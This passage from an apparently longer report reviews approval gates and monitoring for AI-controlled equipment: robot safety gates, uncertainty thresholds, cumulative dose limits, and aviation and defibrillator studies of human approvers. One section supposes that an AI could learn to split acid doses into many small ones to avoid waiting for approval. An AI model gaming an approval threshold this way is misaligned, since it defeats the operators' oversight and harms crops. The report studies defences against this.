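*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar rule with a fixed order. The gate first blocks actions on a "deny" list, then runs those on an "allow" list, and sends everything else to a person. Actions that nobody thought of when writing the lists therefore go to a person by default.

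A fixed list is easy to inspect, and a mistaken AI cannot move an action to a lower tier by arguing for it. But an action's danger also depends on the circumstances. A list that contains only "run acid pump" does not distinguish a dose that the grower can still drain from one already on its way to the roots, so it should also account for the state of the irrigation pumps. Huang and Zhou also warn that if the categories become too fine, the list becomes a burden to keep up to date.

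Neither source tested its rule, so no detection or false-alarm rates are available. The main argument for fixed lists is that an engineer can see what they do.

### Matching against a hazard library

A household robot that takes spoken commands cannot rely on a short list, because people can ask it for almost anything. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a gate built for this situation. A language model first examines the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. It checks for physical and psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that would appear only afterwards, such as an object left where somebody could trip over it. It also lists any missing information.

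The gate then matches each hazard to a library of templates that the researchers wrote, drawing on a safety standard for personal care robots. Each template contains conditions that would prevent the harm. Fixed rules produce one of three results:

- The gate rejects the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
- It defers to a person if it cannot tell whether a severe hazard is preventable, if a hazard has no template, if critical information is missing, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
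- Otherwise, it authorises the command.

Authorisation comes with a contract, a set of conditions taken from the matching templates. Software checks the robot's plan against the contract before anything moves, and checks again around each action. If the robot violates a condition, it halts, and the planner cannot restart it.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four alternatives on 230 written commands. Two were language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only a prompt to classify each command. The other two, SELP and RoboGuard, were earlier systems that check robot commands or plans against constraints.

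| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

This is a good result on clearly safe and clearly unsafe commands. None of the 100 unsafe commands got through. By the rule of three used earlier for clean doses, the true rate of unsafe commands getting through is below about 3 percent, though only for commands like those in the test. The two prompted models also stopped every unsafe command, but partly by deferring many safe ones. GPT-4o deferred 48 percent of safe commands and Gemini 80 percent, which would soon frustrate users.

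The last column shows that SafeGate deferred only about 13 of the roughly 46 ambiguous commands, although ambiguous commands call for asking a person. The paper presents this partly as a strength, because the gate authorised commands it could resolve by reasoning. That may be fair in some cases. But the headline figure of zero covers only commands labelled unsafe, so it would not include an ambiguous command that SafeGate wrongly authorised.

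The gate defers when the language model identifies a hazard that has no template in the library, which is the right default. But if the model fails to identify a hazard, none of the rules applies and the gate authorises the command. The fixed rules can only catch hazards that the model lists, so an irreversible action should probably go to a person even when that list is empty.

In a simulated household, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous test tasks, while RoboGuard allowed 28. The test included no safe tasks, so a gate that refused every command would have done just as well. The researchers also ran the full system on a real robot but described the results only in words.

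### Asking when the AI is unsure

Another approach is to ask a person whenever the AI is in doubt. A well-known early version is KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). For example, someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model writes up to four possible actions, plus "an option not listed here", and gives a confidence for each. If exactly one option passes a threshold, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

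The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. The researchers first collect N example situations in which they know the correct action. For each one they compute 1 minus the model's confidence in that action, so a high score means that the model gave the correct answer little credit. They then choose a failure rate ε that they can tolerate and find q, which is the score in position

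⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

when they arrange the scores from smallest to largest. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. With 400 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 15 percent, q is the 341st smallest score. If that score happened to be 0.7, the robot would keep every option with a confidence of 30 percent or more.

If new situations resemble the examples, the correct action will be among the options that the robot keeps at least 85 percent of the time. This works even if the model's confidence figures are poor, because a worse model simply produces a lower threshold, more options and more questions. When the researchers replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, the plans still met the target, but the robot needed help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent. (In practice, they used a slightly stricter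 ε to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

KnowNo was tested on real robots in two settings. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75 percent. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent. The "simpler threshold" method in the table adds up the model's confidence figures without correcting them.

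| Test and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food, simpler threshold | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food, no help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler threshold | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | None |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than the simpler method, but it still asked for help at least once in 92 percent of the food test's trials. The kitchen robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks, although 87 percent of its plans were correct. KnowNo's guarantee does not cover failures to carry out a correct plan, because it assumes that the robot can do whatever it plans.

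Later work has kept the method but narrowed the claim. Samani and Atkeson treat KnowNo as a way to limit risk when no independent program can verify an action, as when only the user knows which bowl is meant. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the guarantee is an average and assumes that the calibration examples and the new cases are exchangeable, roughly as if all were drawn from the same pile. That is less plausible when one action changes the situation for the next. Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, but new sequences still have to resemble the old ones. According to Derner, the guarantee does not carry over to a different domain. A threshold calibrated on kitchen tasks would therefore be of little use to a grower working with acid.

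Two other papers try to improve the threshold. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports that badly distributed confidence scores lead to large sets of options and too many questions, so it reshapes the scores before setting the threshold. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by running whole tasks and counting the failures, which accounts for how an early doubtful step affects later ones.

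For physical actions, a bigger problem is that doubt and danger are different things. KnowNo counts failures without weighing them, so putting a sponge in the wrong drawer and putting a metal bowl in the microwave are both one failure. Derner's own gate, CATWAY, adds the missing weights. An operator assigns a cost to each kind of mistake, for example 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 1 for an unnecessary question. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, and asking about an unsafe one costs 2, the gate acts when

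20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the instruction is clear. This gives p > 18/19, or about 95 percent. If the only alternative is that the instruction is ambiguous, with a cost of 5 for acting and none for asking, 83 percent is enough. The reasoning is the same as in the cost condition for approval, except that the gate applies it to each instruction separately.

In tests with three small language models, CATWAY carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. Its average cost on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an agent with no gate. In new robot settings, without any refitting, its cost was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher. All of these tests involved decisions about text, and no robot moved. The tests also showed a problem with measuring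 confidence only by how many of a model's answers agree. CATWAY takes ten answers from the model and combines the vote with other scores. When Derner used the vote alone, the gate carried out no clear instructions for two of the six model configurations. The ten answers often agree, so the gate often gets the same confidence figure, and if that figure is below the threshold, it asks every time instead of acting.

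None of these refinements helps when the AI is confident for a bad reason. With the worn pH probe, the AI is confident that the water needs acid, so an uncertainty threshold lets the dose through. Such a threshold is therefore useful for requiring approval of actions that would otherwise run automatically, but it is a poor basis for skipping approval of actions on the fixed list.

### Small doses that add up

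All three methods check one proposal at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over many small actions. Suppose the operating envelope allows the AI to add up to 20 millilitres of acid without asking, because such a small amount can do no harm. The worn probe keeps reading 7.5 however much acid goes in, so the AI adds 20 millilitres every five minutes and reaches 400 millilitres after about an hour and a half. Over a full day, it would add 5.76 litres, and every dose would be within the rules.

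If an AI's training rewards quick corrections, it might learn that twenty small doses go through faster than one large dose that has to wait for the grower's approval. It could learn this without any intent to deceive.

Huang and Zhou describe this as damage from actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". They propose nested limits, including limits on how often an agent may act and how much it may use in total. They report no tests of the idea, but both kinds of limit are useful. A limit of one 20-millilitre dose per hour gives people time to notice a problem, but still allows 480 millilitres a day. A limit of 60 millilitres in any 24-hour period stops the AI after three doses. The limit must apply to any 24-hour period because a counter that resets at midnight would allow 60 millilitres at 11:50 p.m. and another 60 at 12:10 a.m.

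The grower can choose the limit by asking what would happen if the whole amount were added by mistake. If 60 unneeded millilitres would do no harm, the total is low-risk in the same sense as a single vent movement. The counter should measure acid at the pump rather than count the AI's requests, so that it includes doses given by hand or by a second AI.

The envelope's limits on opening and speed are enough for vents, because if the AI opens a vent by 3 percent and then closes it by 3 percent, the vent is back where it started. Acid, pesticide and motor wear accumulate, so they need a limit on the running total.

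When the AI reaches the limit, the next dose should go to the grower for approval, with the total on the screen: "This would bring the last 24 hours to 80 ml." That total may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a grower who knows that the tank rarely needs more than 30 ml a day would have a reason to check the probe.

A limit on one actuator cannot catch every harmful combination of actions. Closing the vents or turning up the heating may be fine alone, but doing both on a sunny day can overheat the greenhouse. An interlock on the air temperature handles this better than a longer list of forbidden pairs.

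### A detector at CERN and an older habit in power grids

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these parts. It proposes a language model that would help the operators of the Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT), which provides the timing for ALICE, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. ALICE cannot record physics data without FIT, and operators watch FIT's control system around the clock. When an alarm appears, they have to work out from several tools, often quickly, whether the cause is a communication glitch, a wrong setting or broken hardware.

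At first, the assistant could only read measurements, alarm histories and approved documents, on a network with no internet connection. It would show the operators which version of each document it had used. This stage would let them assess its advice before a mistake could affect the equipment.

Later, the assistant could propose a small set of "Quick Commands". These are procedures, such as resetting certain electronics boards under known safe conditions, that experts have approved in advance with limits on their settings. The assistant would present the command with reasons for running it and a preview of the low-level operations, and an operator with the right role would have to confirm it. The command service would then check the detector's state and block the command if, for instance, the beam was not in the expected condition or there was a conflicting alarm.

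Writing the commands in advance is probably the strongest part of this design, because the AI selects from a short menu that engineers can test item by item instead of composing new instructions for expensive hardware. The preview also helps because it lets an operator compare the stated purpose with what the electronics will do. In the published description, the state check comes after the operator's confirmation. Running it beforehand as well would save the operator from reviewing commands that the service will block.

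Power utilities have used a simpler form of this sequence, called select-before-operate, for decades. To open a circuit breaker, a control-room computer first sends a "select" message, which identifies the breaker and the operation. The device in the substation checks the message, repeats it back and starts a timer. The computer then sends an "operate" message, and the device acts only if this message matches the selection and arrives before the time runs out. DNP3, a protocol common among North American utilities, works this way, and the international standard IEC 61850 offers a version too.

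Binding, expiry and a final match are therefore old and well-tried ideas. Select-before-operate mainly protects against garbled messages and operating the wrong breaker, not against a bad decision. The same computer normally sends both messages, so an AI controlling that computer would hold both keys. For two-key approval, a designer would have to put a person, or at least a separate system, between "select" and "operate".

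### The approver in a prototype

Tests of a prototype can show that a gate blocks a hazard its designers listed. SafeGate showed this for 100 unsafe commands, and Wu and colleagues showed it for attempts to reuse an approval. Engineers should repeat such tests after every update, since they take little effort.

Tests of approval gates usually assume how the person will respond. Obi and colleagues counted a deferred command as blocked, because the robot doesn't move while it waits. Four of their 100 unsafe commands were deferred, and a careless person could still have approved them. Ren and colleagues assumed that people always help faithfully, and their food-sorting test used a simulated person who always liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts. If real people chose the wrong option in one request out of ten, the share of correct plans in the kitchen test could fall from 87 to about 80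 percent, which is below the target. CATWAY does penalize asking about an unsafe instruction, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. But Derner set the penalty by preference and did not measure how often people insist.

In the plan for the CERN assistant, real operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the researchers would also track diagnosis times, workload and trust. These measures are sensible, but they cannot give a detection rate, which is the share of bad commands that operators catch. An operator who accepts a wrong suggestion may also mark it as correct, which would raise the accuracy figure. To measure the detection rate, Mermer and colleagues would have to plant bad commands among the suggestions.

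## Experiments on people who approve a machine's proposals

Since around 1990, aviation researchers have planted bad commands among good ones to see how many of the bad ones pilots catch. The work began because the US Federal Aviation Administration was changing how pilots receive clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control such as a new route or altitude. At the time, controllers gave clearances by radio, and pilots typed the relevant parts into the flight computer, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route. A new system called data link would send clearances as digital messages. The flight computer could then load a clearance by itself, and the pilot would only have to accept or reject it.

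This puts the pilot in nearly the same position as the grower with the acid dose. The main difference is that a human controller writes the clearance, although the flight computer still determines how the aircraft follows it.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, and a pilot who noticed it could refuse the machine's proposed action or intervene. The experiment also examined time pressure and display design.

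An earlier conference paper by Olson and Sarter (1999), *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, explains the conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance sets the wrong goal. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot did not expect or want. This report adds the greenhouse examples in the table.

| Conflict | What is wrong | Greenhouse example |
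|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The instruction breaks a rule or another constraint | Spray a pesticide too close to harvest |
| Impossible goal | The instruction doesn't fit the present state, such as a "descent" to an altitude above the aircraft | "Lower the pH to 5.8" when it is already 5.5 |
| Automation does less than expected | Part of the instruction is missing | The pump doses one of two tanks |
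| Automation does more than expected | Something extra happens | The controller adds the acid and also restarts irrigation |
| Automation does it differently | The method is wrong | The pump injects the whole dose at once instead of over ten minutes |

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the proposed action go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. This is strong evidence that asking for consent doesn't ensure that people understand what they are consenting to, because the pilots were qualified, were flying a familiar type of aircraft, and had a conflict to find in every descent. However, the researchers chose the eight conflict situations, so the rate at which pilots missed them is not an error rate for ordinary flights.

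Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a 757 pilot selects a different landing runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude limits entered for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the air traffic controller still expects the pilot to respect the original limits. The pilot sees that the runway has changed as intended and has no reason to check whether anything was deleted.

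Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to monitor by checking particular instruments to confirm what they expect. That works well for noticing that an expected event hasn't happened, but poorly for noticing that an unexpected one has. If the grower monitored this way, they would check the acid dose and miss the more dangerous restart of irrigation.

An approval screen should therefore list everything a proposal would change, including anything it would delete or restart. The gate can produce this list by comparing the settings before and after the proposed action. The problem is probably worse with present AI than with a flight computer, because an AI that writes its own plan can add steps that no designer anticipated.

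### Evidence on the screen that nobody sees

Olson and Sarter attributed the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Olson reports a simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of the error still missed it. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike. A flight computer also shows only a small part of its data at a time, so pilots have to realise they need a piece of information and then remember which page it is on.

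Loading clearances automatically also left pilots less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft began to climb, some responded late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. An approver who doesn't know the current state can therefore miss a bad proposal and then lose time working out why the equipment is behaving unexpectedly. For example, a grower might approve adding acid without knowing the tank's pH, see the plants wilt and spend the afternoon inspecting the irrigation pipes.

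Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were less likely than those with fewer or more hours to notice the automation doing something inappropriate. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet seen enough in service to replace it. If that is right, a grower may be worse at judging proposals after a year than after a week, and refresher training should come before anyone has had an accident.

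Olson (1999) found in a doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection of errors. This makes sense, because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to check the clearance. But low trust in automated systems also contributed to poor detection, which is odd, because sceptical pilots should have done better if the only problem was too much trust in machines.

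One possible explanation is that pilots who distrust automation use it less and know less about how it behaves. The pilots presumably brought their level of trust to the experiment, so it is hard to say whether the distrust itself did any harm. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that telling growers to be suspicious of the AI would improve their detection rate. They might do better if they knew what the controller does when it receives a command.

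A second person in the same cockpit may not help much either. Olson, citing Mosier and Skitka (1998), explains that the second crew member catches relatively few errors because both people have a similar understanding of the situation and the automation. That fits the earlier calculation in which a second approver with the same screen added almost nothing.

### Thunderstorms and missing runways

A smaller experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured detection rates. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, tested nine airline pilots who averaged more than 13,000 flying hours. Each pilot flew ten simulated approaches of about 20 minutes. Each approach included five changes to the clearance, two of which were bad. One bad change sent the aircraft into a thunderstorm. The other contained a routing error,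 such as directing the aircraft to a runway that did not exist at its destination.

The researchers recorded 163 responses to bad clearances. They excluded 28 from the routing analysis because those clearances sent the aircraft back the way it had come. Pilots in busy airspace sometimes get such instructions for good reasons, so it wasn't clear that the participants should have refused.

| Error | Number analysed | Detected |
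|---|---|---|
| Route into a thunderstorm | 83 | 96% |
| Wrong approach point or destination | 52 | 55% |

The difference was statistically significant, but the lower figure is imprecise. If the 52 trials were independent, a result of 55 percent would be consistent with a true rate from about 41 to 69 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because the trials came from only nine people at one airline.

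The pilots were the same in both rows, so the gap must come from differences between the errors. The weather radar and the aircraft's route appeared on the same map, so a pilot could see where they crossed. Pilots also considered avoiding storms their own job. To catch a routing error, they had to compare the clearance with a chart or with what they remembered about the airport. They also knew that controllers often choose routes for reasons the crew can't see.

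An approver of an AI's proposals may face the same disadvantage. If the AI proposes an odd dose, the grower may assume that it has detected something in the data. Putting a hand-held meter reading beside the AI's reading would make a probe error more like a storm on the radar, because the grower could see the disagreement without knowing how the AI reached its conclusion.

These results also show how easily a tester could get a flattering detection rate by choosing which errors to plant. The pilots caught roughly 80 percent of the errors in the table overall, but a test with only thunderstorms would have given 96 percent. Both figures are above the 8 percent break-even point for the acid dose, but neither would be good evidence of how often people catch other kinds of errors. A company that reports a detection rate should therefore say which errors it planted.

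Experience with weather may not be enough to catch a bad plan when a machine does the planning. Olson describes an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) with a computer aid that suggested flight plans. When the aid failed to allow for where a storm was heading, pilots often followed its risky suggestions. Olson treats this as a case where the aid's reasoning was too complex for the pilot to judge. The experiment is closer to approving an AI's proposal than the clearance experiments are, because the machine chose the plan. It also suggests that an approver who is good at recognising a danger on a map can still miss it in a plan if the screen does not show the plan's assumptions.

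### What helped pilots notice earlier

Hahn and Hansman delivered clearances in three ways: by voice, as text and as graphics on the flight displays. Pilots eventually caught 91 percent of the bad clearances with graphics, 78 percent with text and 76 percent by voice. The sample was too small to show that this difference was real. The effect on speed was clearer:

| Delivery | Thunderstorm errors rejected at first review |
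|---|---|
| Graphics | 100% |
| Voice | 56% |
| Text | 52% |

"At first review" means that the pilot rejected the clearance without first accepting it, repeating it to the controller or entering it in the flight computer. With voice or text, pilots caught many of the remaining errors at one of those later steps. Catching an error late works in an aircraft because a pilot who accepts a route into a distant storm may have several minutes to change course.

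If the acid pump starts seconds after the grower approves, the figures for first review are more relevant than the 96 percent that pilots eventually achieved. A text-only screen that looks excellent by the final count might then let through nearly half of the errors. This comparison may be too harsh, because the pilots knew that more steps would follow and might have looked harder if their first answer had been final. But it is a good reason to wait a minute between approval and release, with a cancel button on the screen, since the dose can be delayed that long and the grower gets another chance to notice an error.

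Graphics had drawbacks too. Pilots said they could evaluate a picture quickly, but details such as altitude restrictions and runway changes were hard to make out. They found text compact and accurate. Four of the nine pilots ranked graphics first and four ranked text first. Hahn and Hansman recommended combining the two. For an acid dose, the screen could show a graph of the tank's pH over the past day, with the exact amount of acid written beneath it. If the line had stayed flat at 7.5 after two earlier doses, the grower would have good reason to suspect the probe.

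It is less clear whether approvers should do part of the work themselves, such as typing in the dose. Pilots in the MIT experiment caught 42 percent of routing errors when they entered the clearance by hand and 64 percent when the computer entered it. Typing may have used attention they could have spent on the route as a whole. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the keyboard was unlike a real aircraft's, which probably made typing harder.

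Two other experiments suggest the opposite. In an earlier study at the same laboratory, Chandra gave six pilots a total of 60 bad clearances, and the results indicated that automation might make pilots worse at detecting them. But each form of delivery had its own procedure, so the study could not separate the effect of automation from that of the display. Olson provides stronger evidence, finding that automatic loading reduced pilots' awareness of their altitude. Typing a number may help people notice that it is wrong but leave them less time to ask whether the whole plan makes sense.

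A grower who has to type "400" may catch a misplaced zero but not a bad reading from a worn probe. The gate's fixed checks can already catch most misplaced zeros, so it would be better to have the grower type in a fresh meter reading.

Repeating the clearance aloud, which pilots call readback, seemed to help when the computer did the typing and to hurt when the pilot did, but there were too few trials to confirm either effect. Pilots rated most procedures higher for awareness when they included a readback. The picture is the only display change here with a statistically significant benefit, mainly that pilots noticed errors sooner.

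Olson also recommends displays that show why the automation is acting and what it will do next, and that use colour or sound to mark important changes. These recommendations are sensible given the errors pilots make. With present AI, though, displays should explain an action with measurements, not with the AI's own argument.

### What pilots say they want

Before the simulator experiment, Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. They shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. About 78 percent said automation had surprised them at some point.

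A survey of what pilots would like doesn't measure how well they would do with it. The simulator study suggests that they overestimated how much control consent would give them, since an approver who overlooks an unwanted action has no real control over it.

It is sensible to relax the rule for tasks that are not critical, as an operating envelope does for vent movements. Relaxing it under time pressure is harder to justify. The exception is attractive because a busy pilot has less attention for each request, but that pilot also has less attention for noticing when to use a veto. Olson cites a review by Edland and Svenson which found that people under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to lock onto one strategy. This would affect decisions about whether to veto an action as much as decisions about whether to approve it. A busy grower would therefore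 do better to postpone the acid doses than to switch them to automatic release.

### Deciding when to step in

Management by exception removes most of the requests, but somebody still has to decide when an exception has occurred. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods examined this decision in free flight, a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other. Controllers would step in only if something went wrong.

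Nobody was using free flight yet, so the researchers wrote mock handbook pages for it and invented incidents. They asked four experienced controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher, who works on flights from the ground, to solve each incident together. The group had a still picture of a radar screen to draw on and no strict time limit.

In the incident that the paper describes most fully, two streams of traffic are about to cross when one aircraft loses its radio. It has just reported that it is starting to climb, and the equipment that reports its altitude may have failed as well. Nobody knows how high it is or whether it will fly on to its home airport or land somewhere nearer. The participants considered four responses and found a problem with each:

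| Response | Problem |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | Too much sudden work, and perhaps twice the separation needed |
| Have every aircraft announce its moves in advance | Too many messages during an emergency |
| Take control of only the nearest aircraft | Those behind could still do anything, and mixing the two groups could bring aircraft together |
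| Warn the others about the silent aircraft | Nobody can say where it is going |

The controllers' job was to handle exceptions, but they never agreed on an answer and talked themselves out of handling this one. Eventually one asked, "do we have to do anything?", and another suggested that the incoming pilots could see the silent aircraft better on their own displays.

The underlying difficulty is that waiting gives a controller better evidence but worse options. A controller who acts early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so must restrict many of them, and the pilots may not see why. Waiting leaves less time, and the controller must then give detailed orders to a few aircraft in a situation that is already deteriorating.

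The same thing can happen with the greenhouse heating. At 2 a.m. the air is half a degree too cold, and the AI is already increasing the heat. If the grower takes over now, the two corrections may add up and overheat the crop. If the grower waits until 4 a.m. and the AI has failed, the boiler may not be able to warm the greenhouse before the plants freeze. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report from the Hoogovens steelworks that describes a similar problem. Supervisors there did not know how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections, so they often left problems to grow.

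An alarm doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to choose the temperature that triggers it. An alarm at 15.5 degrees gets the grower up for problems that the AI would have solved, while one at 12 degrees makes the grower take over in the middle of an emergency. Dekker and Woods recommend displaying how hard the automation is working to keep conditions on target. A message that the heating now needs 95 percent of its capacity to hold 16 degrees, up from 60 percent, would warn the grower before the temperature dropped.

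It is also difficult to learn from experience when to intervene, because intervening early removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. A grower who takes over at 2 a.m. and saves the crop will never know whether the AI would have saved it too. After several interventions that seem needless, the grower may start waiting longer, until a close call prompts them to step in early again.

The experiment has no success rate and no comparison with management by consent, so it cannot show which arrangement is safer. The participants had also only just learned the rules. Dekker and Woods argue that practice would help only slightly, because acting early would still be hard to justify and acting late would still leave little time. That argument is convincing for continuous processes such as traffic or heating, but it applies less to a single acid dose with a ten-minute veto period, because the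 grower knows exactly what will happen and the deadline for objecting. Consent makes the timing even easier, because the grower decides at a set moment before the machine acts.

### A button on a defibrillator

Unlike these experiments, a study of defibrillators compares approval with direct automatic control. An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of a person whose heart has stopped pumping and determines whether an electric shock is needed. If it is, a semi-automatic model requires the rescuer to press a button to give the shock, while a fully automatic model gives it by itself.

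Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, randomly assigned 236 first-year medical students to the two types of device, 118 to each. The students had not yet attended any medical courses, although 28 had earlier training as nurses, paramedics or emergency technicians. Each student used a training device, which delivers no current, on a manikin, with only the device's voice prompts and pictures as instructions. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, they repeated the test with the same type of device.

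| Result | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to shock, before the lecture | 77.5 seconds | 85.2 seconds |
| Safe shocks, before the lecture | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Average time to shock, after the lecture | 55.0 seconds | 59.6 seconds |
| Safe shocks, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Students who failed to give a shock, after the lecture | 0 | 3 |

The students were faster with the button, even though asking for confirmation might be expected to slow them down. Part of the difference came from the devices' built-in timing. The semi-automatic device was ready 18 seconds after it began its analysis, while the automatic one waited 21 seconds before giving the shock. Beckers and colleagues considered this three-second difference too small to explain the results. But in the second test, the margin of error for the 4.6-second gap runs from about 2 to 7 seconds, so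 the built-in delay could account for all of it. The safest conclusion is that pressing the button added no noticeable delay.

A shock counted as safe if the student was not touching the manikin when it came. The differences in safety amount to four students in the first test and two in the second, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested each student alone, so there were no relatives or other helpers to keep away, which may be the main reason for having a button.

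Three students in the automatic group gave no shock in the second test. The voice prompts confused them, and they turned the device off while trying to press a shock button. They had expected to give approval to a machine that didn't need it. (The paper's conclusion that every student could deliver a shock in under a minute is therefore wrong. The average was under a minute, but the slowest took 95 seconds.)

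These three failures may matter more than the few seconds between the groups. Beckers and colleagues cite a 10 percent fall in survival for every minute without treatment. At that rate, the gap in the first test would lower survival by a little over one percentage point. Three failures among 118 students is a rate of 2.5 percent, and getting no shock harms a patient far more than a delay of a few seconds. A greenhouse system that operates vents automatically but needs approval to add acid could cause the same confusion, so the screen should show clearly when the equipment will act without a response.

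The division of work is also sensible. The rescuer can't judge the heart rhythm and doesn't have to. Before pressing the button, they only have to check that nobody is touching the patient, which the machine may not be able to detect. Approval of an acid dose could work the same way. The grower may have little to add to the AI's calculation of the dose, but anyone standing in the greenhouse can see whether a worker is leaning over the tank or a hose has come loose.

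The study did not test how often people would stop a wrong shock, because the device never recommended one. It measured how much was lost by asking for approval, which in that setting was close to zero. It also couldn't measure reluctance well. No student refused to use the device, but some people might hesitate to press the button with a real patient in front of them. A fully automatic device would then have an advantage that a test on a manikin cannot detect.

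### What a simulator leaves out

The most important difference between these experiments and daily work is that errors were much more common in the experiments. Each pilot in the MIT experiment was due to see 20 bad clearances in a series of 50, and a pilot who has just caught an error is likely to look closely at the next message. A grower who sees one harmful dose in a hundred, at one dose a day, might go more than three months without a reason to reject one. People therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary use than in a simulator, and records of daily approvals are a better guide to how far attention declines.

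Researchers plant many errors because rare ones make an experiment very long. To measure a detection rate of about 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, they need around 96 harmful proposals. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, they need 9,600 proposals in total, which would take 160 hours, or four working weeks, to review at one minute each. Thirty people could share the work and finish in less than a day, but each would see only about three harmful proposals and would finish before getting bored.

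Short experiments also miss the shortcuts people develop over several months, such as approving from the notification without opening the proposal. None of the pilots had time to develop such habits. The defibrillator study ran for about two weeks, and Beckers and colleagues called for further research on whether the skills last.

Other features of a simulator could make people perform worse than they would in real work. The MIT pilots had to use an unfamiliar keyboard, and a new clearance arrived after a fixed time whether or not they had finished checking the last one. They might have caught more errors in their own aircraft. A mistake in a simulator also harms nobody, which can make people less careful, although knowing that a researcher is watching may make them more careful.

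An operator can avoid some of these problems by planting harmless test proposals in routine work. The gate would show the grower a bad acid dose, record the answer and then cancel the dose whatever the answer. The cancellation has to be reliable, since a test dose that reached the pump would cause the damage the test was meant to prevent. Testing one grower once a week would produce 52 results a year, enough to measure a detection rate near 50 percent to within about 14 percentage points. A company with twelve reviewers could collect 96 results by testing each one eight times, spread over a couple of months so that bad proposals stay rare.

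## Cooling systems, plants and laboratories in use

In 2016, Google began using AI to advise the operators of its data centres' cooling systems. In autumn 2017 the AI began to control the equipment directly, a change Google announced in August 2018. The equipment includes pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines), which carry away the heat from the computers. A slightly wrong setting usually wastes some electricity until someone corrects it, so most of the AI's actions carry little risk. A complete cooling failure would be far more serious, because the computers would overheat.

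### Why Google stopped asking

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the version that gave advice. Google and its AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict how much energy a building would use for each unit of energy its computers used. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommended action would stay within operating limits. The operators vetted the recommendations and changed the settings themselves.

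Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain why this changed. The operators had learned some useful habits from the AI, such as spreading the cooling over more machines. But they said that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

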